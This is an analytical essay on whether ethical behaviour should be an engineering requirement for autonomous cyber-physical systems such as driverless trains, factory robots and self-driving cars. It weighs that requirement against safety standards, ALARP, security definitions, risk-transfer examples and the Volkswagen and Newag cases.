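# Machine Ethics as a Design Requirement for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems, Weighed Against Safety and Security

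## Autonomous cyber-physical systems and the demand that they behave ethically

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines whose own behaviour meets ethical standards. It began as a mostly philosophical subject, but since about 2015 a small group of engineers has applied it to trains, factory robots, self-guided vehicles and whole industrial plants. They claim that ethical behaviour should be a requirement for such systems, alongside safety (freedom from intolerable risk of harm) and security (protection against deliberate attack). In engineering, a requirement is a stated property that a system must be shown to have before it is accepted.

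Suppose a driverless train detects a fire on board while running through a tunnel. If it stops at once, the passengers have to climb out into a confined space that is filling with smoke, and rescuers have trouble reaching them. If it carries on to the exit, the evacuation is easier, but the fire has longer to spread through the coaches while the doors are shut. Trentesaux and Karnouskos use this as their standard example. Their paper *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* (2021) points out that the existing rule for human drivers, an emergency stop in case of fire, does not mean "stop right now", so a driver on a high bridge or in a tunnel can judge where to stop. Without a driver, someone has to build that judgement into the train, or it will stop wherever it is when the alarm goes off.

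A train like this is a cyber-physical system, one in which computers sense and control physical processes. So is a robot or a chemical plant. Many such systems are only automatic, which means they carry out responses that their designers fixed in advance for a set of situations listed beforehand. An autonomous system chooses its own actions in situations that nobody listed. In *Ethical stakes of Industry 4.0* (2020), Trentesaux and Caillaud put the boundary where engineers can no longer evaluate all of a machine's possible effects. In their view, this happens once learning machines interact with each other and with people in the networked factories of Industry 4.0. By that standard many driverless trains are automatic, such as an airport shuttle, which may do very little that its designers did not specify.

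Autonomous systems also tend to operate under human supervision. *Machine Ethics*, the introduction by Winfield, Michael and colleagues to a 2019 journal issue on the subject, describes "supervised autonomy", in which people monitor the system and can intervene, but the system itself makes the low-level decisions.

The demand for ethical behaviour covers a system's whole life cycle, from design through testing and operation to disposal. Testing before delivery is not enough if the system keeps learning afterwards, because its behaviour may no longer match what was certified. *The emergence of ethics engineering in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Leitão and Karnouskos, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that at first keeps to the speed limit, then learns from surrounding traffic to exceed it.

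### Rules, results, and who has to be ethical

Engineers in this field mostly avoid deep theories about what ethics is. Trentesaux and Karnouskos count behaviour as ethical insofar as it agrees with a society's cultural expectations about morality and equity. This definition is convenient because engineers can find out what people expect, but a machine that met every expectation of an unjust society would also count as ethical.

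Trentesaux and Caillaud sort a dozen or so factory examples under two ways of judging an action, both borrowed from moral philosophy. Deontology judges an action by whether it follows binding rules or duties, and consequentialism judges it by its expected results. A self-guided vehicle that always stops in front of a worker follows a rule. A machine that estimates where a command would lead, and shuts itself down if somebody would be harmed, acts on expected results. They also list a defective vehicle that cannot stop and tries to steer around the worker. They put this example under both headings, which is reasonable because the vehicle can no longer follow the rule about stopping.

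Rules make it fairly clear after an accident what should have happened and who is responsible. But as Trentesaux and Karnouskos concede, engineers cannot write a rule for every situation, and two rules may apply at once and contradict each other. Reasoning from consequences handles unexpected situations better, but it requires a numerical value for every outcome and a limit on how far ahead to count effects. It is often unclear whether that limit should be a few seconds, days or years.

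The same article crosses these two approaches with a separate distinction, about who is supposed to be ethical. Ethical design is ethical conduct by the people who design, sell and use a system. The design of ethical systems is machine ethics proper and concerns how the system itself behaves. That gives four combinations, and the article offers an example of each:

| | Judged by rules (deontology) | Judged by results (consequentialism) |
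|---|---|---|
| Ethical design of systems | A researcher may not design a system that gives away personal data | A researcher picks the design approach with the lowest risk of hijacking |
| Design of ethical systems | A robot may not harm a human | A robot always acts to keep casualties as low as possible |

Most of the existing work concerns the conduct of people. Winfield and colleagues, who divide the field in much the same way, call this by far the larger branch, and it has produced many principles, standards and charters for engineers. Trentesaux and Karnouskos treat ethical design as a necessary condition and then set it aside. It is not sufficient, although a company could reasonably expect honest and careful engineers to make decent products. Every engineer on the train project could sign a charter and keep to it, and the train might still halt in the middle of the tunnel because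 nobody had given it a better option. Still, the conduct of people and the behaviour of machines are less separate than they appear in the table. A person wrote the robot's rule or picked the quantity it minimises, so a failure in the machine's behaviour will usually have a human decision behind it.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos set a stricter test for a whole plant or railway, under which the system behaves ethically if its overall behaviour meets the ethical expectations of all the stakeholders it involves or affects. They admit that well-behaved parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole, and that stakeholders who contradict each other will need either a consensus or a ranking. A secular society, for example, they mention, puts the law above religious preferences. Stakeholders nearly always disagree about something, so a large part of applying this test is working out the ranking, which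 the definition does not supply.

The proposed behaviours are often modest. A plant might alert managers when someone is lying motionless on the floor, change how a robot shares work with a tired operator, guide firefighters to the injured, or keep heat and noise within comfortable limits. These behaviours are closer to ordinary consideration for others than to philosophical dilemmas. Most of them would require monitoring workers closely, which is itself an ethical problem.

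### How much ethics the machine itself needs

A machine can meet an ethical standard without doing any ethical reasoning. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four classes. An ethical impact agent only has effects that matter morally, as a digital watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Moor's examples are the device that warns pilots when they are near the ground and the cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about varied situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor favored explicit agents as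 the target because he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit agents too modest.

If the designers program the train always to run on to the tunnel exit before it stops, the train is an implicit ethical agent, and the designers have done all the moral reasoning in advance. If the train instead estimates the likely casualties at several stopping places and chooses among them, it is an explicit agent, or close to one. But as the designers add exceptions to the simple rule for the length of the tunnel, the size of the fire and the number of people on board, the two trains at some point become hard to tell apart. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree, and Winfield and colleagues report that it remains controversial.

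If implicit ethics is enough, careful safety engineers already meet much of the demand, and the disagreement with industry is about how thorough that work is. If the demand is for explicit ethics, companies have to pay for a component that hardly anyone has built. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots by 2019, all in constrained laboratory settings. They ask that robots and AI systems with real effects on people be at least implicit ethical agents.

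### Why the question has become pressing

Machines have always hurt people, so harm alone does not explain the new demand that autonomous systems behave ethically. Trentesaux and Karnouskos name three factors behind it: decision autonomy, unpredictable surroundings and social acceptance.

Decision autonomy is the freedom a system has over what it decides and how. As machines cooperate and negotiate with one another and with people, their combined behaviour becomes hard to predict. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes part of the reason. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine, different companies and teams build its components, and sometimes no person or group fully understands how the assembled system will respond to new inputs.

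Designers cannot list every event and system state in an open environment beforehand, so they use learning techniques that let the system adapt, which makes it even harder to predict. The size of this effect depends on the setting. Leitão and Karnouskos note that some industrial settings, such as a factory shop floor, are far more controlled than a city full of connected devices. A metro in its own sealed tunnels is presumably also highly controlled, unlike a freight train on an open line.

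Public acceptance is another concern. Trentesaux and Karnouskos expect the public to be suspicious of autonomous systems, and they fear that even one minor misjudgement could give the whole class of systems a bad name. Driverless trains met such suspicion when London Underground first tested them in April 1964. Allen and colleagues recount that rail workers resisted because they saw a threat to their jobs, and passengers because they did not quite believe the safety claims. By 2006 computers were driving Central Line trains through the stations, with human drivers still in the cab. The 1964 complaints were about jobs and safety, so they do not show that ethical behaviour would have won the public over. Allen and colleagues "feel sure" that most passengers would still prefer human judgement in some crises, including ethical ones, but they cite no survey.

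Public acceptance differs from autonomy and unpredictable surroundings as a reason for ethical design. Autonomy and unpredictable surroundings prevent designers from settling everything in advance, whether or not the public is paying attention. Concern about acceptance motivates a company only to the extent that the public notices and objects.

### Where the demand came from

Machine ethics has used trains as an example from the start. Allen and colleagues opened their article with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch where it will kill one. They asked whether the driverless lines in London, Paris and Copenhagen might turn this classroom puzzle into an engineering task, and they called the trains of the day "ethically oblivious". They argued that nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, and perhaps nobody should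 blame an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance, but the lack of blame doesn't protect the people who might get hurt. To keep harm low, such a system has to consider the possible harmful consequences of its actions when it chooses among them. Critics dispute their claim that this goes beyond traditional product safety, and the article leaves open whose values the engineers should build in.

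Nine years later, Thekkilakattil and Dodig-Crnkovic (2015), in *Ethics Aspects of Embedded and Cyber-Physical Systems*, classed ethics among the important extra-functional properties of a cyber-physical system. Such properties, which include reliability and response time, describe how well a system does its job rather than what the job is. The classification matters because engineers routinely specify and test these properties. The paper's framework, however, concerns responsibility. It traces a system's anomalous behaviour back to the people or software responsible, according to how much autonomy and automation the system has.

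The European Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit (STOA) studied the subject in *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016). In *Designing Ethical Cyber-Physical Industrial Systems*, Trentesaux and Rault (2017) found the literature scarce and mainly about robotics. They asked fellow researchers to consider the welfare of the people who would interact with their systems, and their own possible responsibility after an accident. A companion paper, *Ethical Behaviour of Autonomous Non-Military Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports that industry still had few applications of such systems, partly because nobody could guarantee that they would behave safely.

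The claim took its present form in *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Trentesaux and Karnouskos, 2020), a chapter first published online in 2019. Trentesaux and Karnouskos complained that engineering teams and industrialists often see ethical behaviour as an add-on. They wanted to understand this reluctance and to justify attention to ethics in every phase of the life cycle. They concluded from a case in train transport that the development of an autonomous system is incomplete if it leaves out ethical behaviour. The French railway company SNCF supported the research and funded related projects on autonomous trains, so the complaint came from people who worked with the industry. Their 2021 article added a design for an ethical controller, a component that selects or restricts a system's actions on ethical grounds. In *A Framework Fostering the Consideration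 of Ethics During the Design*, Trentesaux (2022) proposed a method for designers that covers the whole life cycle.

To gauge how much attention the subject was getting, Leitão and Karnouskos searched Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, for English-language documents whose title, abstract or keywords combined "ethics" or "ethical" with artificial intelligence, cyber-physical systems or intelligent systems. The search returned 3,815 documents, with exponential growth in the last five years. The main fields of application were medicine and autonomous driving. Only 68, about 1.8 per cent, dealt directly with ethics in industrial cyber-physical systems. The earliest of these appeared in 2013, and security was a prominent theme.

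The study does not give the share of all research on intelligent systems that concerns industrial cyber-physical systems, and without it nobody can say whether 68 papers is few or whether 1.8 per cent is a sign of neglect. The count could also miss relevant work, such as a paper on driverless trains that never uses the term "cyber-physical". It is also out of date, since it predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Still, 68 papers in roughly nine years was a small literature for engineers looking for guidance at the time.

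## Do safety and security already cover ethics?

A company that already spends heavily on safety and security can fairly ask what a separate ethical requirement would add. The answer depends on what those two terms cover, and standards committees use "safety" to cover more than most outsiders expect.

### What the standards mean by safety and security

The basic vocabulary of safety comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which advises writers of standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Because a safe product in this sense still carries some risk, the guide discourages using "safety" as a label. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers may take the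 second as a promise that the helmet removes all risk.

Designers make a product safe by first working out who will use it or be affected by it, including people who cannot easily judge the danger, and how those people will use and predictably misuse it. They then list the hazards from installation to disposal, estimate each risk, and reduce any intolerable risk until it is tolerable. To reduce a risk, they first change the design, then add guards and protective devices, and use warnings last because people may ignore them.

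Whether a system is safe then depends on what counts as tolerable risk. The guide defines this as the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, uses the same wording and traces it to the guide's 1999 edition. The guide also mentions cost effectiveness, suitability for purpose, and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. IEC adds, in a definition for energy storage systems, that intolerable risk needs to be defined case by case. An engineer can measure how often a brake fails but cannot determine by measurement how many failures people ought to tolerate.

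Societies tolerate very different levels of risk in different settings. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, contrast motor vehicles, where the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, with commercial aircraft, where it accepts tens. In a workshop talk on ISO's view of tolerability, Billarand (2022) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sets different individual risk targets for a cancer-causing chemical depending on how many people it reaches, so two people breathing the same chemical may be entitled to different levels of protection.

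So safety contains an ethical judgement from the start. In the guide, however, that judgement depends on what a society currently accepts, and "acceptable" and "tolerable" are treated as synonyms. A society can accept risks to miners or migrant workers that it should not accept. Trentesaux and Karnouskos take ethical behaviour to mean agreement with a society's expectations, so their definition has the same weakness.

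Under a British rule known as ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", a company must keep reducing a risk even when it is within the tolerable limit, until the next step would cost grossly more than the safety gained is worth. To use invented figures, the company would have to fit a £5,000 sensor that halved a robot's chance of crushing somebody, but it could stop if the next halving would cost £5 million and save one life in ten thousand years. The test of gross disproportion goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a miner. In guidance from 2001, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set rough limits for the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk.

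ALARP provides less guidance on who should bear the remaining risk. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) observe that nuclear regulators discuss how to balance risks against each other, while much other guidance requires only that the risk of the whole system be as low as reasonably practicable. They also point out that ALARP does not count benefits outside safety. For example, network intrusion detection software makes a system more secure, but it needs regular updates, and each update makes it harder to show that the system is still safe. Under ALARP, the gain in security can't justify the extra safety risk. Presumably, neither could a gain in privacy or fairness.

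Security has a different structure. IADC's *Security*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, reproduces several definitions from a 2007 American standard for industrial control systems. The most useful defines security as preventing illegal or unwanted penetration of a control system, or interference with its "proper and intended operation". Another requires confidence that unauthorised people can neither change the software nor use its functions, while authorised people can do both.

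Safety and security overlap because attacks on machines can injure people. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview of the ISA/IEC 62443 standards by the industry alliance ISAGCA, lists danger to workers and the public, environmental damage, lost reputation and financial loss among the possible results of an attack. The IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) separates the fields roughly by motive, assigning reasonably foreseeable misuse to safety and malevolent or unauthorised action to security. By that division, a worker who props a guard door open because it is slow is a safety problem, while a saboteur who disables the same door is a matter for security.

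Unlike the definition of safety, the definition of security does not mention the values of society. Unless the word "proper" implies such values, security protects whatever operation somebody intended equally well, whether the intention was good or bad.

### Three views of the relation

Ethics might, as far as machines are concerned, reduce to safety. Few engineers defend this as a thesis, but a broad enough definition of safety has the same effect. Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety in machine learning as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty where the possible outcomes are harmful. Risk is the expected cost of the outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, as when a system meets conditions that its training data did not contain. Then they bring fairness in as a kind of safety factor. If R<sub>p</sub> is the risk of harm to members of a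 protected group, such as a racial minority, and R<sub>u</sub> is the risk to everybody else, the designer can require that

R<sub>p</sub> / R<sub>u</sub> ≤ 5/4.

The number comes from the four-fifths rule in the study of discrimination. A requirement that most people would call ethical has become a constraint that an engineer can give to an optimiser.

Widening the notion of harm also gives this result. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter for safety engineers, starts from injury, property loss and pollution, then adds "any other loss of worth considered by regulation or stakeholders to be deleterious". Under that clause, safety covers almost any ethical complaint that a stakeholder makes.

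Trentesaux and Caillaud treat safety as one part of ethics, which they conclude is the "more global and inclusive" concept. They use the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's definition of ethics as aiming at a good life, with and for others, in just institutions. In their view, researchers who build safety rules into machines are already doing rule-based ethics, but with "good" narrowed to "safe".

*Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) shows what ethics might include besides safety and security. Its table of 21 ethical requirements for robots begins with those two and also lists privacy, transparency, fairness, human autonomy and dignity. The table includes reliability and the quality of components as well, and by that standard almost any virtue of a well-made machine counts as ethical. A category that wide is of little use to an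 engineer. Treating safety as part of ethics doesn't make it less important, however, since the paper still advises designers to put safety first.

The remaining view is that ethics and safety complement each other. *Ethical Behaviour of Autonomous Non-Military Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes adding "ethicality" as a new dimension of dependability studies, the engineering work that deals with properties such as reliability and safety. Menon and Alexander similarly want developers to set out the ethical argument for a system in a separate document that refers to the safety argument.

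Security offers a precedent for this arrangement. According to IEC, the 2010 parts of IEC 61508, a major series of standards for safety functions in control systems, already recognised that security can affect safety. Engineers still wrote separate security standards rather than treating security as a branch of safety, because stopping an intelligent attacker takes different methods from preventing a valve from sticking. The precedent applies to ethics only if ethical problems also need methods that safety engineers lack.

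The second and third views are compatible. Ethics as a whole can include the value of not hurting people, while an ethical requirement in a specification covers whatever the safety and security requirements leave out. Only the first view implies that a company needs no new requirement.

### The case that a safe system is ethical enough

Trentesaux and Caillaud list the belief that safety studies are enough as one of five forms of reluctance towards ethics among engineers and researchers. They mention it mainly as an obstacle, but it deserves more serious consideration.

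Safety, as Guide 51 defines it, already covers the environment, the whole life cycle, foreseeable misuse and vulnerable users. It also refers to the values of society, and lets engineers take those values from regulators and standards committees, who have a better claim to speak for the public than engineers do. Safety engineers have decades of practice in finding hazards and proving that they have dealt with them, and ethics has much less to offer for either task. Menon and Alexander, who favour explicit ethical requirements, admit that there may be no consensus on the right ethics for a machine, and that acceptable behaviour varies between countries and fields of use.

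Many of the behaviours that machine ethicists ask for are also safety functions. About half of the factory examples that Trentesaux and Caillaud list could appear in an ordinary safety or security specification, including a robot that anticipates human errors and a plant that monitors for sabotage. Even deciding where to stop a train that is on fire in a tunnel is primarily a safety problem, because the train's designers want the stopping point with the lowest expected harm.

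The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2013), where he calls attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided and proposes a new science of safety engineering for intelligent agents instead. He challenges researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even as they improve their own design. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he described the goal of machine ethics as an "artificial ethicist" that passes moral judgement on humanity, and he worried especially about decisions over who lives and dies. He had earlier written that people need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding".

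This worry is sensible for a system that reasons freely about right and wrong, because it can reach a conclusion its makers never imagined and act on it. To a safety engineer, an unpredictable component that controls a train is a hazard, whatever its goals. The ethical controllers that engineers propose for trains and factories are much more limited, but a milder version of the objection still applies, since every extra component can fail.

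Yampolskiy's argument is about how to meet an ethical requirement, not whether a machine's behaviour needs one, so a company can accept all of it and still specify ethical behaviour. He explicitly argues against full ethical agents, which Moor did not favour either. Yampolskiy should be content if the designers of the tunnel train fix its stopping point in advance, but they would still be settling an ethical question, and somebody could still check whether they had settled it well.

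He also asks that machines obey the law, including privacy law, competition law and the law against fraud. "Safe, secure and lawful" is a considerably stronger standard than "safe and secure", and a critic has to argue against the stronger one.

### Safe, secure and wrong

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test, but on the road it let some cars emit up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About eleven million vehicles worldwide contained the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

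This example is weaker evidence against the safety view than critics suggest. Guide 51 counts damage to health and to the environment as harm, so the extra pollution was already a safety matter and the definition does not need widening. Functional safety, a narrower practice that in cars deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, failed to catch the pollution because the emissions software worked exactly as its developers wanted. Good security would have kept it working that way by protecting it from tampering.

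The deception was also wrong in itself, apart from the pollution. A second manufacturer could sell equally dirty cars in a country with looser limits and openly publish the figures. It would do the same harm per car without deceiving anybody. To treat the deception itself as a safety problem, an engineer would have to count being misled as a harm, even to buyers whose health never suffered. In practice, every safety argument rests on tests, and a machine that behaves differently when it detects a test makes the evidence worthless. Safety engineers therefore depend on honesty, even though it is not part of their definition of harm.

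A dispute over trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag is harder to treat as a matter of safety. Some of its Impuls trains would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who reported in December 2023 that the software contained conditions for locking a train. One condition was a long period of standing still, and another involved the coordinates of workshops that competed with Newag for repairs. Newag denied putting any such lock into the software, called hacking a threat to railway safety, and sued the researchers and the workshop. Those cases were still open at the end of 2024, so this report treats the claim as an allegation.

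Suppose a manufacturer did do this. A train locked in the workshop is safe in the sense that it injures nobody and breaks nothing, but the operator loses money and the passengers lose their service. The wide definition in *Definitions and Terminology* would cover these losses, because stakeholders consider them harmful. But the manufacturer is also a stakeholder, and it would lose repair work if the lock were removed. To decide which loss counts, somebody has to decide who is entitled to what, and calculating expected harm doesn't help with that.

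Security makes the dispute worse because both sides could cite the same standard. Under the industrial definition, security means protecting software from unauthorised people and keeping it accessible to authorised ones, but the definition doesn't specify who grants authorisation. If the manufacturer does, the lock is a security feature and the researchers are attackers, whereas the lock is the attack if authorisation comes from the railway that bought the train.

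In the last case, a plant might give every worker a badge with a location sensor so that robots slow down when someone comes near. Injuries fall and the data are encrypted, but management then starts using the same data to rank workers by speed and time their toilet visits. Trentesaux and Caillaud warn of this kind of diversion when they ask how anyone can ensure that sensors meant for operators' wellbeing will not be used to maximise profit or to justify political or religious positions. Their list of ethical behaviours includes a monitoring system that never discloses how individual operators perform.

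Some of what is wrong in the plant could count as harm to health, since constant surveillance may cause stress, but only if the workers find out and mind. If a manager secretly studies a worker's movements for years and she never learns of it, she suffers no stress, but most people would still think the company had wronged her. Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition of safety also excludes outcomes below a threshold of severity, so small indignities are not safety issues, however many there are.

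The demand for lawfulness applies unevenly to these three cases. Volkswagen clearly fails it. The train lock would fail it if a court found that the lock existed and broke the law. The badges fail it only in places with strong privacy or employment law. By this standard, a company that sells the same plant with identical software in thirty countries would be ethical in some of them and not in others. Laws also tend to be written after the technology they regulate, and autonomous systems are partly defined by having to handle situations that nobody listed in advance.

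If harm includes deception, unfair exclusion from a market and loss of privacy, then safety suffices, because a safe system is ethical enough by definition. But safety engineers then have to do the work of ethics, and their methods don't transfer easily. They estimate severity in agreed units, such as deaths or repair costs, and there are no agreed units for being spied on. *Definitions and Terminology* allows for this by letting risk be a list of separate quantities that nobody has to add up, but without a common unit the designer has to compare them herself.

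These cases support machine ethics less than its advocates might like, because people decided to cheat the test and would have decided to lock the trains and misuse the badges. They are failures of ethical design, and an ethical controller inside the car would not have helped if the same managers had specified it. An ethical requirement on behaviour could have helped a little if somebody outside the company had checked it. An inspector can test a requirement such as "The car controls its emissions on the road as it does in the laboratory."

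### Moving risk from one group to another

Deception and surveillance are at the edge of what safety engineers deal with. Road deaths are well within their field, but even there the total harm leaves an ethical question open. The following example compares two driving policies for a fleet of autonomous cars. All the figures, including those for human drivers, are invented.

| Deaths per year | Occupants | Cyclists | Total |
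|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Policy A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Policy B | 35 | 60 | 95 |

An engineer who minimises total deaths has to pick B, which saves thirty lives a year compared with human driving, five more than A. But under B, ten more cyclists die each year than under human driving, and cyclists' share of the deaths rises from 40 to 63 per cent. Under A, deaths in each group fall by a fifth, so the shares stay the same.

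Menon and Alexander hold that a shift like the one in B needs explicit justification even though overall risk has fallen. They also raise the question of consent. People exposed to an autonomous vehicle usually do not know the principles that guide its behavior, and they have not necessarily agreed to the share of risk it gives them. Menon and Alexander don't claim that such a shift is always wrong. They compare it to compulsory vaccination, which lowers overall mortality but harms a small number of vulnerable people.

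Software could end up following policy B without anyone programming it to sacrifice cyclists. Menon and Alexander discuss a car that keeps closer to a small car than to a truck in the next lane. Human drivers do the same. This lowers the risk to the car's own occupants but puts the people in the smaller car at a disadvantage. A few centimetres of lane position could change who dies over millions of trips, even though they make no visible difference on any one trip.

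*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares the way a self-driving car's programming distributes risk to the effect of a bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle. The bar protects the vehicle and its occupants but makes a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one don't choose to kill anybody, and in a single crash it may be impossible to tell whether the bar made the difference. The effect does show up in statistics, which regulators can act on, as the European Union did when it restricted bull bars. The comparison is a good answer to engineers who dismiss the trolley problem as far-fetched, because a car's programming will distribute risk even if the car never faces a clear choice between one victim and five.

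An ordinary safety process might well approve B. Guide 51 tells designers to consider everyone affected by a product and warns them against reducing one risk in a way that creates another, but only if the new risk is intolerable. If the invented country has a million cyclists and a million car occupants, a cyclist's yearly risk of death under B is 6 in 100,000, up from 5 in 100,000 with human drivers. That is still below the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for risks imposed on the public. The ALARP test would then be whether the makers could reasonably reduce the total any further, and B already has the lower total.

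The opening principles of the German ethics code for automated vehicles, which Bonnefon and colleagues cite, would not rule out B either. They make improved safety for all road users the primary purpose of automated driving, and allow licensing only if a system is expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Both policies pass this test, although B is hard to reconcile with the words "all road users". A later rule is more relevant because it forbids those who generate the risks of mobility to sacrifice people who are not involved.

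The fairness constraint from Varshney and Alemzadeh seems to do better. If cyclists count as a protected group, the ratio of their risk to the occupants' risk is 60/35, or about 1.7, which is well over 5/4, so B fails. But the result depends on the number of cyclists. If there are four million, the same sixty deaths give each a risk of 15 in a million, against 35 in a million for occupants, and B passes easily. Yet the cyclists are still worse off than they were under human drivers, and by just as much. The constraint doesn't detect this transfer of risk because it compares the groups with each other at a given moment, rather than comparing each group's risk over time.

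There is a serious case for B, which saves five more people a year than A. Replacing A with B saves 25 occupants and kills 20 more cyclists, so anyone who prefers A has to hold that a cyclist's death matters at least 1.25 times as much as an occupant's, or that something besides the number of deaths matters. The objection that B transfers risk from occupants to cyclists is strong when the cyclists are mostly people who can't afford the cars. It would largely disappear if everybody cycled and rode in cars to the same extent, because B would then lower everyone's risk.

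The case for A starts from who creates the danger and who benefits from it. Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI* quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who thinks it would not be unreasonable to put the cyclist's safety above the driver's. He suggests that whoever introduces a risk to society should bear the brunt of it. A cyclist has accepted the ordinary dangers of the road, but she did not choose to share it with robot cars and she gets little from them. The principle is an imperfect fit for passengers in a robot taxi, who did not design its software. It fits the manufacturer better, but the manufacturer is not physically at risk in a crash.

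Commercial pressure is likely to favour the occupants. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), ran six online studies and found that participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred for themselves cars that protect the passengers no matter what. The purchases were hypothetical. Still, a manufacturer that wanted to please its customers would tend to choose something like B, and in this example it could defend the choice with an excellent safety record.

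Menon and Alexander think engineers can discuss such problems at least partly in the language of safety. They describe several "risk profiles", or policies for balancing one risk against another. Under "fairness in improvement", designers try to give every individual risk a similar reduction, which for an autonomous car may mean keeping the proportions that human drivers produce, as Policy A does. Under "fairness in outcome", they aim for similar levels of risk and work on the greatest risks first. The invented figures give no clear winner by that standard, because the worse-off group suffers sixty deaths under either policy, though the two groups' totals are slightly closer under A. A test engineer can check the numbers each profile leads to, but she can't determine from the accident data which profile to adopt.

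A short rule against transfer could forbid the system from raising the yearly risk of death for any group of road users above the level that human drivers impose. An engineer could verify compliance using the data she already collects for safety. In this example, the rule would exclude B and admit A, and five more people would die each year than under B. But if the designers split cyclists into adults and children, or into those who ride by day and those who ride at night, A might also raise the risk for one of those groups. With fine enough divisions, nearly every policy makes somebody worse off, so the rule only works once someone has decided which groups count.

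## The argument for equal standing, premise by premise

A rule against making any group of road users worse off could have the same standing as a maximum braking distance in at least four senses, and whether it should depends on which sense is meant.

The boldest reading of equal standing is equal weight, where an ethical concern counts as much as a safety concern whenever the two conflict. If a plant can stop its robots in time only by tracking every worker to the centimetre, safety does not automatically override privacy. Equal standing could also mean an equal place in the engineering process. Engineers would specify the ethical behaviour, test it, and hold the product back if it failed, as they do after a failed brake test. Some people may mean equal money and expertise, so that a company with forty safety engineers would need more than one part-time ethicist. Others may mean equal legal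 force, so that a regulator could withdraw a product for an ethical failure as readily as for a safety failure.

A company can accept some of these readings and reject others. It might let a failed privacy test block a release and still put safety first in every conflict. It might spend little on a property that is cheap to check, yet never ship a product without it. Trentesaux and Karnouskos seem to want the equal place in the process, since they ask for attention to ethics in every phase of the life cycle. They also call safety "of paramount importance", which is hard to reconcile with equal weight.

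The argument for equal standing has six premises, most of which appear in their articles in some form:

1. An autonomous system takes decisions that affect people's interests.
2. Its designers cannot settle all of these decisions in advance.
3. Safety and security specifications leave some of them undecided.
4. Leaving ethics out of the design is itself a choice.
5. Ethics added late is costly or ineffective.
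6. People will not accept systems that break social norms.

These premises are supposed to imply that ethical behaviour should have equal standing with safety and security. Many machine ethicists add that the machine itself should reason about ethics, but that claim needs its own defence.

### Decisions that nobody has settled

Hardly anyone disputes that autonomous systems affect people. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) lists transport systems that set ticket prices according to demand, cameras that decide which people to track, and hospital machines that recommend a treatment. A passenger who can't afford a high fare home has lost something, even without being physically hurt.

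This premise may apply to too many machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) interpret the roboticist Matthias Scheutz as claiming that any autonomous robot that could harm its user needs moral reasoning. They reply that if harm includes leaked personal data, every connected television, fridge and kettle would need it too. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about right and wrong. Their other example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack. It gives the estimate to the human operator, who decides what to do.

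This distinction is sound, and it narrows the premise without refuting it. A kettle doesn't choose anything, and Corti leaves the choice to a person. On a train without a driver, there may be nobody else to choose where to stop. The railway could hand the decision to a control room, but Trentesaux and Karnouskos doubt that this works well in a crisis, because people react slowly, have little time and may misjudge the situation. Nallur adds that putting a person into every decision may not be practical at scale. After a large accident, for example, ambulances that had to wait for human approval of each hospital and route could reach people later. So the premise is true of systems that take over a choice but not of many products that companies sell as autonomous, and a company has to check this function by function.

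There is also a historical reason why the question didn't come up sooner. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that industrial robots and automated trains have been around for decades, but they either worked in a space closed off from people or had no means of damaging their surroundings. Driverless cars share the road with people and can damage what is around them.

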